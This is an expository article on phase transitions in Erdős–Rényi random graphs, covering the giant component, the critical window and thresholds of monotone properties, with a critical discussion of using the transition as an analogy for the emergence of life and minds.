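# Erdős–Rényi phase transitions in random graphs and their use as analogies for emergence

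## Random graphs and the comparison with minds

A random graph is a network whose points are linked at random. Mathematicians have studied such networks systematically since 1959. In the field's best-known result, the network consists of small fragments when it has few links. As links are added and the average number per point passes one, a single fragment comes to contain a fixed share of all the points, however many there are, while the other fragments stay small. Mathematicians call this change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing and boiling. Writers on the origin of life, artificial intelligence and consciousness have used it as a model of how something new can arise from many simple parts.

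### Graphs, components and percolation

A graph consists of points (vertices) and links between pairs of points (edges). The positions of the vertices and the lengths of the edges do not matter, and in the basic theory edges have no direction or strength. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end at it. Since every edge has two ends, a graph with n vertices and N edges has average degree c = 2N/n.

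A path is a chain of edges from one vertex to another. A component is a set of vertices that can all reach one another by paths, with no edge leading out of the set. A vertex without edges counts as a component of size one. A graph is connected when all its vertices belong to a single component. A giant component is one that holds a fixed positive fraction of the vertices as n grows.

Physicists study a version of the subject called percolation, in which they keep each edge of a given graph at random with probability p and examine the components that remain. Spencer's *The Giant Component*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of the theory's main paper, describes the standard case, an infinite grid in which only neighbouring points can be linked. Below a critical value of p every component is finite, and above it there is exactly one infinite component. Percolation produces a random graph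 when the starting graph contains every possible edge, so that no vertex is nearer to one vertex than to another.

### Two ways of leaving the edges to chance

The Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi fixed the number of edges and made every graph with n labelled vertices and N edges equally likely. For example, four vertices allow six edges, and there are 20 ways to choose three of the six. In 16 of these, the three edges connect all four vertices, and in the other four they form a triangle that leaves one vertex out. The random graph with four vertices and three edges is therefore connected with probability 0.8. Such counting soon becomes unmanageable as n grows, so nearly all the theorems concern limits.

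In the other model, which Gilbert studied the same year in *Random Graphs* (1959), each possible edge is present with a fixed probability p, independently of all the others. Spencer suggests imagining that every pair of vertices flips a coin. This is the random graph G(n,p). Its number of edges varies from one draw to the next. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the mean is about 500 and the standard deviation about 22. The average degree is close to np.

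In their survey *Random Graphs*, Kang and Petrášek (2014) call the two models essentially equivalent when N equals p times the number of possible edges. They also describe a process that adds edges one at a time, choosing each at random from those still missing. After N steps, it yields exactly the Erdős–Rényi model. Most recent work uses G(n,p) because its independent edges make the calculations easier.

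The theorems describe what happens "with high probability", meaning with a probability that tends to 1 as n tends to infinity. This is a statement about a sequence of larger and larger graphs, and it does not specify how large n must be before the probability is close to 1. Also, events that each have high probability may not be likely to all occur together. If p = 2/n, for example, two vertices chosen in advance have no edge between them with high probability (0.998 for a thousand vertices and 0.999998 for a million), but the graph has about n edges, so many pairs are connected by one.

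Three rates of growth recur in the results:

| Growth order | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log n (natural logarithm) | about 7 | about 14 |
| n^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When n rises from a thousand to a million, log n only doubles, so a component whose size grows like log n shrinks toward nothing as a share of the graph. A component that grows like n^(2/3) also shrinks as a share, but more slowly, from a tenth of the vertices to a hundredth. Only growth in proportion to n keeps the share constant. These growth rates leave out constant factors, which can be large. In a computer run that Spencer reports, with a million vertices, the largest component had 168 vertices after 400,000 edges, about twelve times log n. After 600,000 edges, it had 309,433.

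### The papers of 1959 and 1960

In *On random graphs I* (1959), Erdős and Rényi asked when a random graph becomes connected. They posed four questions: how likely the graph is to be connected, how many vertices lie outside its largest component, how many components it has, and, if edges are added one at a time, which edge makes it connected. Erdős and Hassler Whitney had partly solved the connectedness problem twenty years earlier but never published their result.

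All four answers depend on how the graph behaves when the number of edges N is near ½ n log n. Erdős and Rényi proved that, around this point, the graph almost always consists of one large component plus some isolated vertices, so it becomes connected when the last isolated vertex receives an edge. Counting the isolated vertices shows why the threshold is ½ n log n. If N = ½ n log n + yn, where y measures how far the graph is past the threshold, the average degree is log n + 2y. A given vertex then has no edges with probability close to e^(−log n − 2y) = e^(−2y)/n, so the graph has about e^(−2y) isolated vertices on average. Their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare events, so the probability that there are none tends to exp(−e^(−2y)).

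For a million vertices, ½ n log n is about 6.9 million edges. The limiting formula gives a chance that the graph is connected of about 0.06 per cent at 5.9 million edges, 37 per cent at 6.9 million and 87 per cent at 7.9 million.

The 1959 paper ends with a question about the largest component and the typical structure of the graph at other numbers of edges. Erdős and Rényi (1960) took up this question in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, treating the number of edges, N, as a kind of time. For many properties they found a threshold number of edges that depends on the number of vertices, n. Graphs with far fewer edges almost surely lack the property, and graphs with far more almost surely have it. The paper's most famous result is that the size of the largest component is of order log n while N/n stays below ½, of order n^(2/3) when N/n is ½, and of order n beyond that. They called this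 double jump "one of the most striking facts concerning random graphs". N/n = ½ means an average degree of one, so Spencer's run of a million vertices crossed this point at 500,000 edges, when only one in a million of the possible edges was present.

In a shorter account with the same title, *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi divided the graph's evolution into five phases. While N is very small compared with n, every component is a tree, which has no closed loops. When N is a fixed fraction of n, less than half, some components with a single loop appear among the trees. The giant component forms once N passes n/2 and then absorbs the smaller components, generally taking the larger of them sooner. The graph becomes connected at around ½ n log n edges. With many more edges, all the vertices have nearly the same degree.

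Erdős and Rényi were themselves the first to use these results as analogies. Their 1960 paper presents the growing random graph as a simplified model of railway, road and electricity networks, and suggests that richer versions, with several sorts of points and connections, might describe the growth of "organic structures of living matter". Their shorter account adds social relations. In both, they say that anyone who wants to describe a real system should replace the assumption that all connections are equally likely with a more realistic one. Later writers who borrowed the analogy have not always done so.

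### Buttons and threads

The image that made the theorem widely known comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman of the Santa Fe Institute. *Connectivity-Based Phase Transition* (Normand, 2011), an interactive demonstration of the image, traces it to Kauffman's book *At Home in the Universe* (1995) and the mathematics behind it to Gilbert, Erdős and Rényi. In the version retold in Prospect's *Simplicity and the origin of life* (2004), some 10,000 buttons lie scattered on a floor. Someone repeatedly picks two at random and ties them together with a thread, whether or not they already have threads. The largest cluster of buttons grows slowly for a long time, then very fast as the number of threads approaches and passes half the number of buttons. Soon most of the buttons are connected, and further threads mostly join buttons already in the cluster.

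The buttons are vertices, the threads are edges, and 5,000 threads for 10,000 buttons gives an average degree of one. The picture therefore represents the theorem accurately, though "soon" is imprecise. Going by the proportions in Spencer's run, the largest cluster would hold about three in ten buttons at 6,000 threads.

Kauffman was interested in how life began. In his proposal, the buttons stand for chemicals and the threads for reactions that some of the chemicals catalyze, until they form a closed, self-sustaining network. Prospect calls the idea speculative and controversial but finds it persuasive, mainly because it makes life an all-or-nothing event, absent with too few connections and inevitable with one or two more. The button model, however, has intermediate states, such as a cluster containing three in ten of the buttons, and no single thread marks the point at which a giant cluster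 appears.

The sudden change in this picture comes from tying the threads at random. A person who wanted to join all 10,000 buttons could tie the first to the second, the second to the third and so on, and would finish with 9,999 threads, whereas random tying needs about 46,000. But the person working in order would see no sudden change, because the cluster would grow by exactly one button per thread. With random tying, clusters form separately and then merge, which makes the largest one grow rapidly.

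### From networks to minds

Nerve cells with random wiring were a subject of mathematics before Erdős and Rényi wrote. Mathematical biologists calculated in 1951 how much of a very large random net a signal could reach from one starting neuron. The share rises steeply with the number of outgoing fibres per neuron, and it comes to 0.8 when each neuron has two. That was a result about reach, with no claim about thought or experience. The later comparison goes further, and it can be put as an argument:

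> Adding links to a network produces a new global property, suddenly and without a designer. A brain or an artificial system is a network of many connected parts. So a mind may arise in the same way once enough parts are connected.

"Enough" is ambiguous here. In the theorem, whether a giant component appears depends on the number of links per part, not on the number of parts alone. A random graph with a thousand vertices and a thousand edges will usually have a component of about 800 vertices, whereas Spencer's graph with a million vertices and 400,000 edges had none larger than 168. The theorem therefore doesn't support the argument that a system will become conscious because it is big.

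"Mind" is ambiguous too. It can refer to access consciousness, which means that information is available within a system for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. It can also refer to phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience, such as tasting coffee, is like for whoever has it.

The argument also runs together three claims, about suddenness, novelty and explanation, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

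Whether a rise looks sudden depends on what the axes measure. In a random graph with a million vertices, the rise of the giant component looks like a vertical line when the axis covers all half a trillion possible edges. It looks more gradual when the axis covers only the edges actually added, because going from 400,000 to 600,000 edges takes 200,000 separate steps. Anyone who claims that a mind would appear suddenly has to name the quantity that rises and the quantity it is plotted against. For random graphs, these are the share of vertices in the largest component and the average degree, but there is no agreed choice of either for minds.

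A property can be new without arriving suddenly. The buttons tied in order become connected gradually, but at the end they all hang together, which was not true at the start. Novelty requires the whole to have a property that the parts lack, and how far the giant component meets this requirement is open to dispute. Every graph has components, even a graph with no edges, and the giant one differs from the rest in how its size grows with n. On one view that is a difference of degree; on another, a component that spans a fixed share of an unlimited network is a new kind of thing. The corresponding claim about phenomenal consciousness is stronger, since only those who hold that experience is present in all matter suppose that a single neuron has a small amount of it.

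The most important claim is that connection would explain the mind. In a random graph the explanation is complete, because the giant component can be derived from the rule for placing edges alone. An observed correlation between connectivity and consciousness would be much weaker. Suppose that some measure of connectivity in the brain crossed a threshold whenever a patient woke from an anaesthetic. That would be a useful discovery about when consciousness returns, but it wouldn't explain why this much connection should be accompanied by experience. Access consciousness is easier to explain through connectivity, since the availability of information across a system depends at least partly on which parts can reach which others, and a component is a set of parts that can all reach one another. The definition of phenomenal consciousness includes nothing about reach, so an argument from connectivity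 to experience needs a further premise.

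## How the giant component appears

Exploring a component outward from one of its vertices explains why the turning point is an average degree of one. The same exploration gives the size of the giant component and explains why there is only one.

### Exploring outward from one vertex

In the random graph G(n,p) with p = c/n, the average degree is close to c. Breadth-first search finds the component containing any chosen vertex. It lists the vertex, then its neighbours, then their unlisted neighbours, and so on. When no vertex on the list has an unlisted neighbour, the list is the whole component. Kang and Petrášek use Richard Karp's argument, based on this search, that the critical value of c is 1.

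Each vertex on the list has about n candidates for a new neighbour and is joined to each with probability c/n, so it adds c new vertices on average. For large n, the number added follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k new vertices is e^(−c)c^k/k!. With c = 1, a vertex adds no new vertices 37 per cent of the time, one 37 per cent of the time, and two or more 26 per cent of the time.

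While the search has covered only a small part of the graph, the number of new neighbors found at each vertex follows nearly the same distribution, independently of the rest. The search then grows like a family tree in which each person has a random number of children, which mathematicians call a branching process. Spencer traces it to a question about the extinction of surnames that Francis Galton posed in 1873 and the clergyman Henry Watson took up.

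The generations of the family have average sizes 1, c, c², c³ and so on. If c is below one, these averages shrink and add up to 1/(1 − c), so the family is certain to die out. It has ten members on average when c = 0.9 and a hundred when c = 0.99. If c is above one, the averages grow without limit. The family may still die out early, since the first member may have no children, but it has some probability S of going on for ever.

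To find S, note that a family dies out exactly when the line of every child dies out. With k children this has probability (1 − S)^k. Averaging over k gives

1 − S = Σ e^(−c) (c^k/k!) (1 − S)^k = e^(−c) · e^(c(1−S)) = e^(−cS),

and therefore S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. Galton and Watson noticed this solution and wrongly concluded that every family dies out. The curve y = 1 − e^(−cS) has slope c at the origin and bends downward, so it meets the line y = S again at a positive S only if c is greater than one. When it does, the positive solution is the correct one.

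### The giant component's share

Once a search has found a fraction δ of the vertices in a finite graph, only the fraction 1 − δ remains, so the average number of new vertices found from each vertex explored falls from c to c(1 − δ). Spencer calls this ecological limitation. With c = 2, the average drops to one when the search has found half the vertices. The queue of vertices still to be explored then shrinks, and it is empty when the search has found about 80 per cent of the vertices.

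So a search either ends early, in a small component, or continues until it has found a fixed share of all vertices. A search from any given vertex has probability S of being the long kind, so about Sn vertices lie in very large components. These vertices all lie in the same component, so S is the giant component's share of the graph. *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (Markbreit, 2026), a set of notes on lectures by the mathematician Michael Krivelevich, derives this share both by this argument and by a much longer count of all the small components, and the results agree.

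| Average degree c | Share S of the giant component | Vertices it gains per extra edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.0% | 3.9 |
| 1.1 | 17.6% | 3.1 |
| 1.2 | 31.4% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 58.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 79.7% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 94.0% | 0.1 |

The last column comes from differentiating the equation for S, given that one edge raises c by 2/n. At an average degree of 1.2, the equation predicts a giant component of about 313,700 vertices in a graph of a million. Spencer's run of that size had one of 309,433 at 600,000 edges, which is the same average degree. Solving the equation for c gives c = −log(1 − S)/S, the average degree needed for the giant component to contain a chosen share S of the vertices. *The Birth of the Giant Component*, by Janson, Knuth and colleagues, mentions the case of one half, which takes n log 2, or about 0.69n, edges.

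### Ten thousand buttons

In Kauffman's example of buttons joined by threads, 4,500 threads among 10,000 buttons give an average degree of 0.9. About 4,100 buttons have no thread, and a button picked at random belongs to a cluster of about ten on average. The largest cluster has roughly a hundred buttons, one per cent of the total, according to Markbreit's formula for the expected number of trees of each size.

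Another 1,000 threads bring the average degree to 1.1. A third of the buttons still have no thread, but the largest cluster should now hold 17.6 per cent of all the buttons, or about 1,760. Adding 22 per cent more threads has made this cluster about seventeen times as large.

The giant's size varies widely around that figure from run to run. Kang and Petrášek give a formula for this spread in G(n,p), and for 10,000 vertices at c = 1.1 the standard deviation is about 400, so a giant of 1,400 or 2,100 vertices would be an ordinary result. At c = 2 the standard deviation is only about 70, and the average size is 7,970.

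### Why there is only one

Suppose two components each held a fraction δ of the vertices. The next random edge would join them with probability about 2δ². In a graph with a million vertices and already more than 500,000 edges, two components that each held a tenth of the vertices would have a one in fifty chance of being joined by the next edge, so they would stay separate for about fifty more edges. If each held a hundredth, they would stay separate for about 5,000 more.

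Spencer points out that this shows only that two giants would be unstable, which is weaker than showing that they do not occur. Markbreit's proof closes the gap in two steps, of which the first rules out components of middling size. The expected number of components with k vertices is at most the number of ways to choose the vertices and a tree connecting them, multiplied by the probability that all the edges of the tree are present and all edges to the outside are absent. As long as k is small compared with n, this product is about

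(n/(ck²)) · (ce^(1−c))^k.

Because ce^(1−c) is below 1 for every c except c = 1, the expected number of components with k vertices falls exponentially as k grows. At c = 2, ce^(1−c) is about 0.74, and a graph with a million vertices has fewer than three trillionths of a component with exactly 100 vertices in expectation. So with high probability, every component either has at most order log n vertices or contains at least some fixed fraction of the graph.

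The proof then joins the big components by sprinkling, which means drawing nearly all of the graph's edges first and adding a few more afterwards. Only a limited number of big components can exist after the first round, since each takes up a fixed fraction of the vertices, and the late edges almost surely connect them. Markbreit sprinkles only about ½ log n edges on average. That is enough in the limit, but for a million vertices it is about seven edges, which would often fail to connect the components. With a thousand late edges, two components each containing a tenth of the vertices would stay unconnected with a probability of about two in a billion.

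The rest of the graph cannot form a second giant component, because without the first one it behaves like a random graph with average degree c(1 − S), which is always below one. When c = 2, for example, this average is 0.41. With 5,500 threads, the roughly 8,240 buttons outside the giant component have an average degree of 0.91, so they look much as the whole collection did at 4,500 threads.

### The three regimes

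| Average degree | Largest component | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| c < 1 | order log n | the largest few are of similar size; none has more than one cycle |
| c = 1 | order n^(2/3) | several are of the same order |
| c > 1 | about Sn, with many cycles | order log n; none has more than one cycle |

These statements hold with high probability for a fixed c, except that at c = 1 a few components may have more than one cycle. The constant in front of log n depends on how close c is to 1. *Combinatorial Properties of The Giant Under Supercritical Percolation* (Diskin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logarithmic components are of order (log n)/ε² when c = 1 − ε or 1 + ε, and describes the same pattern for percolation on several other kinds of graph.

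Spencer gives a rough argument for the exponent 2/3. At c = 1 the branching process is certain to die out, yet its average size is infinite because very large families are only moderately rare. The probability of at least k members is about 0.8/√k, or 8 per cent for a hundred members and 0.8 per cent for ten thousand. The expected number of vertices in components of size k or larger, in a graph with n vertices, is therefore no more than about 0.8n/√k. Any such component contains at least k vertices, so none is likely to exist if k is much greater than n/√k. The quantities k and n/√k are equal when k = n^(2/3).

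### Inside the critical window

The double jump that Erdős and Rényi described appears when c takes only fixed values such as 0.99, 1 and 1.01. Bollobás (1984), in *The evolution of random graphs*, examined graphs whose number of edges is very close to n/2, and Tomasz Łuczak later sharpened the results. On this finer scale the jumps disappear. The right magnification turns out to be

p = 1/n + λn^(−4/3), or equivalently c = 1 + λn^(−1/3),

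where λ can be any number, positive or negative. The critical window consists of the values of p for which λ stays bounded as n grows. When λ is far below zero, the few largest components are nearly equal in size. When it is far above zero, one component is much larger than n^(2/3) and all the others are much smaller.

Within the window, the size of the largest component is n^(2/3) times a number that varies from run to run, however large the graph is. Outside it, the theorems give the size to within a small relative error, or at least its order. David Aldous worked out the distribution within the window in the 1990s. According to the summary of his result in *Critical window for the configuration model* (2016), the component sizes correspond to the lengths of the excursions of a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, with a downward drift that becomes steeper over time. Each excursion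 is a stretch between one record low and the next, and represents the search of a single component.

Aldous also described how the components merge. When λ rises by a small amount Δλ, an edge joins two components of sizes a·n^(2/3) and b·n^(2/3) with probability ab·Δλ, regardless of n. Large components therefore merge with each other faster than small ones do, an effect Spencer compares to gravity.

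He illustrates the process with a run on 100,000 vertices, where raising λ by one means adding about 1,080 edges. At λ = 0 the two largest components had about 800 vertices each. At λ = 2 they had grown to 2,500 and 1,850. By λ = 3 the five largest had merged, along with some smaller ones, into a component of about 9,100 vertices, and the next largest had fewer than 500.

A component is complex if it has more edges than vertices, and hence at least two cycles. In 1988 students of Karp simulated growing random graphs, and word spread that they had never seen two complex components at the same time. This rumour led Janson and colleagues to ask how often two complex components coexist. If the rumour had been true of nearly all large graphs, the first component to become complex in those graphs would always have grown into the giant, and the theory could have been much simpler.

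It was false. Janson and colleagues proved that the probability of never having more than one complex component throughout the process tends to 5π/18, or about 0.87. Spencer's essay states this the wrong way round. They multiplied the probabilities that the complex part stays in one piece each time the graph gains another surplus edge. The first two factors are 72/77 and 216/221, and later ones are even closer to one, so most of the risk of a second complex component comes at the start. In about one run in eight, a second one exists for a while before the two merge. The students had recorded their graphs only at certain moments, including at n/2 edges, when the probability of at most one complex component is 0.9957.

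The width of the window decides how sudden the transition looks in a graph of a given size. Taking λ from −4 to +4, the range that Spencer's run covers, gives these figures:

| Vertices n | n^(−1/3) | Range of average degree | Edges needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.6 to 1.4 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.96 to 1.04 | 40,000 |
| 100,000,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.9991 to 1.0009 | 86 million |

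As the graph grows, the window takes more edges to cross but becomes narrower relative to the number already there. With a hundred billion vertices, a dominant component emerges within a fifth of a per cent of the average degree. With a thousand, the change starts before the graph has two-thirds of the critical number of edges and is still under way at four-thirds of that number, so it is hard to call sudden. Ten thousand buttons are also too few for a clean transition. Their 4,500 and 5,500 threads correspond to λ = −2.2 and λ = +2.2, well inside the window, which is why the size of the giant cluster varied so much in that example.

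### A proof from coin flips

Erdős and Rényi proved their theorem by counting components, and many later proofs use branching processes. Krivelevich and Sudakov (2012), in *The phase transition in random graphs*, gave a short proof that needs little more than a sequence of coin flips. They explore the graph depth first, continuing from the newest vertex and backing up only when that vertex has no unvisited neighbours.

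At any moment, each vertex is untouched, on the current path, or finished. The search finishes with a vertex only after checking it against every untouched vertex and finding no edge, so no edge ever joins a finished vertex to an untouched one. The graph doesn't have to be generated in advance, because each time the search checks a pair of vertices, flipping a coin that lands heads with probability p can determine whether they share an edge. While untouched vertices remain, each edge found moves one of them onto the path.

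Let p = (1 − ε)/n, just below the threshold, and suppose some component has more than k vertices. When the search is about to add the (k + 1)th vertex of that component, it has received k yes answers there from fewer than kn questions, because every question involved one of the first k vertices and each of those has fewer than n possible partners. But kn flips produce only (1 − ε)k yes answers on average. If k is (7/ε²) log n, a surplus this large is so unlikely that, with high probability, it occurs nowhere in the sequence of flips and no component has more than k vertices.

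Krivelevich and Sudakov did not try to find the best constants, and the bound is loose. At c = 0.9, it is about 9,700 vertices for a graph of a million, just under one per cent. For a graph of 10,000 vertices, it is about 6,400, which is of little use because the largest component typically has around a hundred.

Now let p = (1 + ε)/n and stop the search after εn²/2 questions. About ε(1 + ε)n/2 of the answers have been yes, so the search has touched at least about that many vertices. It has also asked about every pair of a finished and an untouched vertex. If almost all the touched vertices were finished, there would be about (ε/2)(1 + ε/2)n² such pairs, which is more than the number of questions asked. Some of the touched vertices must therefore still be on the path, and the calculation shows that there are at least ε²n/5 of them.

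A path lies within a single component, so a component of order n exists. At c = 1.1 the guaranteed path covers 0.2 per cent of the vertices. A variant of the argument guarantees a component with at least εn/2 vertices, or 5 per cent, against a true share of 17.6 per cent. The method doesn't give the exact share, which requires the equation for S, but it does show that the giant component contains a very long path, as Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi first proved in 1981. It also works for values of ε almost as small as n^(−1/3), where the critical window begins.

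### An abrupt start and gradual growth

In the limit of infinite n, the largest component's share of the vertices is zero for every average degree c up to one. For c slightly greater than one, it is about 2(c − 1), so the slope of the share as a function of c jumps from zero to two at c = 1. This jump in slope is the abrupt part of the transition. In a finite graph, the slope changes gradually across the critical window.

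The giant then grows steadily. Janson and colleagues cite Bollobás's result that just above the window, each new edge adds about four vertices to the giant on average. The gain per edge then declines, to about one half at c = 2, because more and more edges fall between vertices already in the giant. Erdős and Rényi showed that a tree of k vertices outside the giant survives for another n/(2k) edges on average, regardless of how long it has already lasted. For 10,000 buttons, that is 500 more threads for a cluster of ten and 5,000 for a single button.

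No single edge produces the giant component, because each edge adds too few vertices to the largest component. Within the window, an edge can join two components of order n^(2/3), but this increases the largest component's share of the vertices by only about n^(−1/3), or one percentage point in a graph with a million vertices. Above the window, an edge can add only a component of order log n to the giant component.

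## Monotone properties and their thresholds

The giant component is one of many features that a random graph acquires within a narrow range of edge probabilities. Triangles appear, the graph becomes connected, and eventually it contains a cycle through every vertex. A theorem with a short proof guarantees a threshold for each of these. Locating a threshold and determining its width are harder, and mathematicians were still settling parts of both problems in autumn 2026.

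### Properties that extra edges cannot destroy

A graph property depends only on the pattern of edges, not on the names of the vertices. It is monotone if adding edges never destroys it. Examples of monotone properties are being connected, containing a triangle (three vertices with an edge between each pair), and having a component that holds at least half of the vertices.

Having an isolated edge, a component that consists of two vertices and the edge between them, is not a monotone property, because adding an edge from either vertex to a third destroys the isolated edge. In G(n,p) with average degree c, a given pair of vertices forms an isolated edge with probability about (c/n)e^(−2c), since one edge must be present and about 2n others absent. The expected number of isolated edges is therefore about ½nce^(−2c). With a million vertices, this number peaks at about 92,000 when the graph has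 250,000 edges and drops to about one at 3.8 million edges. The graph has the property as soon as it has one edge, and has almost surely lost it before becoming connected at around 6.9 million edges.

The probability that a random graph has a monotone property never falls as p increases. We can build the graphs for all p together by giving each possible edge a random number between 0 and 1 and including in the graph at p the edges whose number is at most p. Raising p then only adds edges, so a graph that has the property keeps it. De Silva and Gao (2026) note in *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications* that if some graphs have the property and others don't, the probability rises strictly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. It therefore equals one half at exactly one value of p, called p_c.

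Erdős and Rényi's own definition was looser. *On the "Second" Kahn-Kalai Conjecture* (Dubroff, Kahn and Park, 2025) gives both definitions. Under the original one, a function p* of n is a threshold if the probability of the property tends to 0 whenever p/p* tends to 0, and tends to 1 whenever p/p* tends to infinity. This fixes p* only up to a constant factor, so if 1/n is a threshold, 5/n is too.

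### Why every monotone property has a threshold

Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved in 1987 that every monotone property has a threshold in Erdős and Rényi's sense, and that p_c always serves as one.

Draw k independent copies of G(n,p) on the same vertices and overlay them, keeping an edge if at least one copy has it. Each possible edge then appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is at most kp, so the overlay is itself a random graph with an edge probability no higher than kp. If the overlay lacks the property, every copy lacks it too, because each copy is the overlay with some edges missing. Write P(p) for the probability that G(n,p) has the property. Since the copies are independent,

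1 − P(kp) ≤ (1 − P(p))^k.

At p = p_c, the right-hand side is 2^(−k), so at ten times p_c the property fails with probability below one in a thousand. Replacing p with p_c/k gives P(p_c/k) ≤ 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is less than 0.7/k. At a tenth of p_c, the property has a probability of at most 6.7 per cent. As k grows, the probability tends to 1 at k·p_c and to 0 at p_c/k, as the definition requires.

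The bound below p_c falls much more slowly than the one above it. No proof could improve the lower bound for all properties, because the property of having at least one edge reaches it almost exactly.

The theorem is weaker than the word "threshold" suggests. It allows a property to take a hundredfold range of p to climb from 6.7 per cent to 99.9 per cent. It is also empty when p_c stays fixed as n grows, since a multiple of ½ soon exceeds 1. Consider the condition that vertices 1 and 2 share an edge. Its probability is exactly p, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. (This condition names particular vertices, so it is not a graph property, but the overlay argument covers it all the same.)

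The argument needs independent edges. De Silva and Gao prove a version for graphs whose edges have different probabilities, where the transition occurs as one multiplies all the probabilities by a common factor. In random graphs with vertex degrees fixed in advance, the edges are not independent, and De Silva and Gao point out that a monotone property may then have no threshold.

### Where some thresholds lie

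Akhmejanova and Kupavskii (2026) collect many of the classical threshold values in *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)*. K4 is four vertices with all six possible edges. A perfect matching is a set of edges that divides all the vertices into pairs, and a Hamilton cycle is a closed loop that passes through every vertex exactly once.

| Property | Threshold p* | Average degree there for n = 1,000,000 |
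|---|---|---|
| At least one edge | 1/n² | 0.000001 |
| A triangle | 1/n | 1 |
| A component with a fixed share of the vertices | 1/n | 1 |
| A perfect matching | (log n)/n | 14 |
| Connectivity | (log n)/n | 14 |
| A Hamilton cycle | (log n + log log n)/n | 16 |
| A K4 | n^(−2/3) | 100 |

The entries for triangles and K4 follow from expected counts. There are about n⁴/24 ways to choose four vertices, and all six edges among them are present with probability p⁶. The expected number of K4s is about n⁴p⁶/24, which passes through one when p is of order n^(−2/3).

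A larger pattern can be very unlikely to appear even when its expected number is above 1. One example is a K4 with a tail, which is a single edge joining the K4 to a fifth vertex. In a graph with a million vertices and an average degree of 72, the expected number of K4s with a tail is about 1.7, but the expected number of K4s is only 0.006, so the graph almost certainly contains neither. In the rare cases where it does contain a K4, that K4 has about 288 tails, which raises the average. The threshold for a K4 with a tail is therefore the same as the threshold for a K4.

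In general, the densest part of a fixed graph H sets the threshold for containing H. *A Reformulation of the Discrete Convexity Conjecture via k-Thresholds* (Ascoli, He and colleagues, 2026) states the rule, which goes back to Erdős, Rényi and Bollobás: if d(H) is the largest ratio of edges to vertices in any subgraph of H, the threshold is n^(−1/d(H)). A K4 has six edges and four vertices, so d(H) is 3/2, with or without the tail.

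Connectivity, perfect matchings and Hamilton cycles involve every vertex, and the usual obstacle to them is a vertex with too few edges. A graph cannot be connected or have a perfect matching while some vertex has no edges. A Hamilton cycle needs at least two edges at every vertex, and a random graph reaches that point slightly later as edges are added.

### Coarse and sharp thresholds

A threshold is sharp if, for every fixed ε > 0, the probability of the property tends to 0 at (1 − ε)p* and to 1 at (1 + ε)p*. It is coarse if the rise in probability stays spread over a constant factor in p.

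Triangles have a coarse threshold. With p = c/n, their expected number tends to c³/6 and their number follows a Poisson distribution in the limit, so the probability of at least one triangle tends to 1 − exp(−c³/6). This limit is 15 per cent at c = 1, 74 per cent at c = 2 and 99 per cent at c = 3. The probabilities are nearly the same for a thousand vertices as for a billion.

Connectivity has a sharp threshold. When p = (log n + a)/n, the probability that the graph is connected tends to exp(−e^(−a)), which is Erdős and Rényi's 1959 theorem in different notation. The table below uses both limiting formulas to find where the probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent.

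| Vertices n | Average degree, triangles | Average degree, connectivity | Ratio of ends, connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 to 2.40 | 6.1 to 9.2 | 1.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 to 2.40 | 13.0 to 16.1 | 1.24 |
| 100,000,000,000 | 0.86 to 2.40 | 24.5 to 27.6 | 1.13 |

Measured in average degree, the transition to connectivity spans a range of 3.1, about twice the 1.5 for the appearance of the first triangle. It counts as sharp only because its threshold moves to higher degrees as the graph grows while the width of the range stays the same, so the width shrinks relative to the threshold. It does so very slowly. For the width to fall to one per cent of the threshold, the graph would need about 10^134 vertices, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sharpness describes the limit as the number of vertices goes to infinity, and in a network of realistic size a sharp threshold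 may look no more sudden than a coarse one.

### Symmetry and the width of the window

Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai (1996) proved that symmetry alone makes the transition narrow. For every monotone graph property, the probability that a random graph has the property rises from near 0 to near 1 within a range of p whose width is at most of order 1/log n. The proof uses how often adding or removing a single edge changes whether the graph has the property.

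Call an edge pivotal if, given all the other edges, the graph has the property when this edge is present and lacks it when the edge is absent. The influence of an edge is the probability that it is pivotal. Suppose for a moment that each edge e has its own probability p_e. Raising p_e slightly changes the outcome only when e is pivotal, so P grows at a rate equal to the influence of e. Raising all the probabilities together adds up these effects:

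dP/dp = the sum of the influences of all possible edges.

This is Russo's formula. A steep rise therefore requires a large total influence. For the condition that vertices 1 and 2 share an edge, that edge has influence 1 and every other edge has influence 0. The total is 1, so P rises with slope 1.

A graph property cannot concentrate influence in this way. Since it ignores the names of the vertices, and a renaming can carry any edge to any other, all N = n(n − 1)/2 possible edges have the same influence. Jeff Kahn, Kalai and Nathan Linial had shown in 1988, for p = ½, that among N independent yes-or-no choices at least one has an influence of at least a constant times P(1 − P)(log N)/N. Together with Jean Bourgain and Yitzhak Katznelson, they extended the result to other probabilities in 1992. If one edge has this much influence, then by symmetry all N of them do, and the total is at least

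dP/dp ≥ K · P(1 − P) · log n

for some constant K.

Dividing by P(1 − P) turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). The log-odds therefore rise at a rate of at least K log n. They increase by 9.2 as P goes from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, so this rise happens within a range of p no wider than 9.2/(K log n). Bourgain and Kalai later reduced the bound on the width for graph properties to nearly 1/(log n)².

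Many properties have much narrower windows than this. For example, the property of having at least half of all possible edges has a total influence of about 0.8√N at p = ½, which is about 560,000 for a million vertices. Its window has width of order 1/n.

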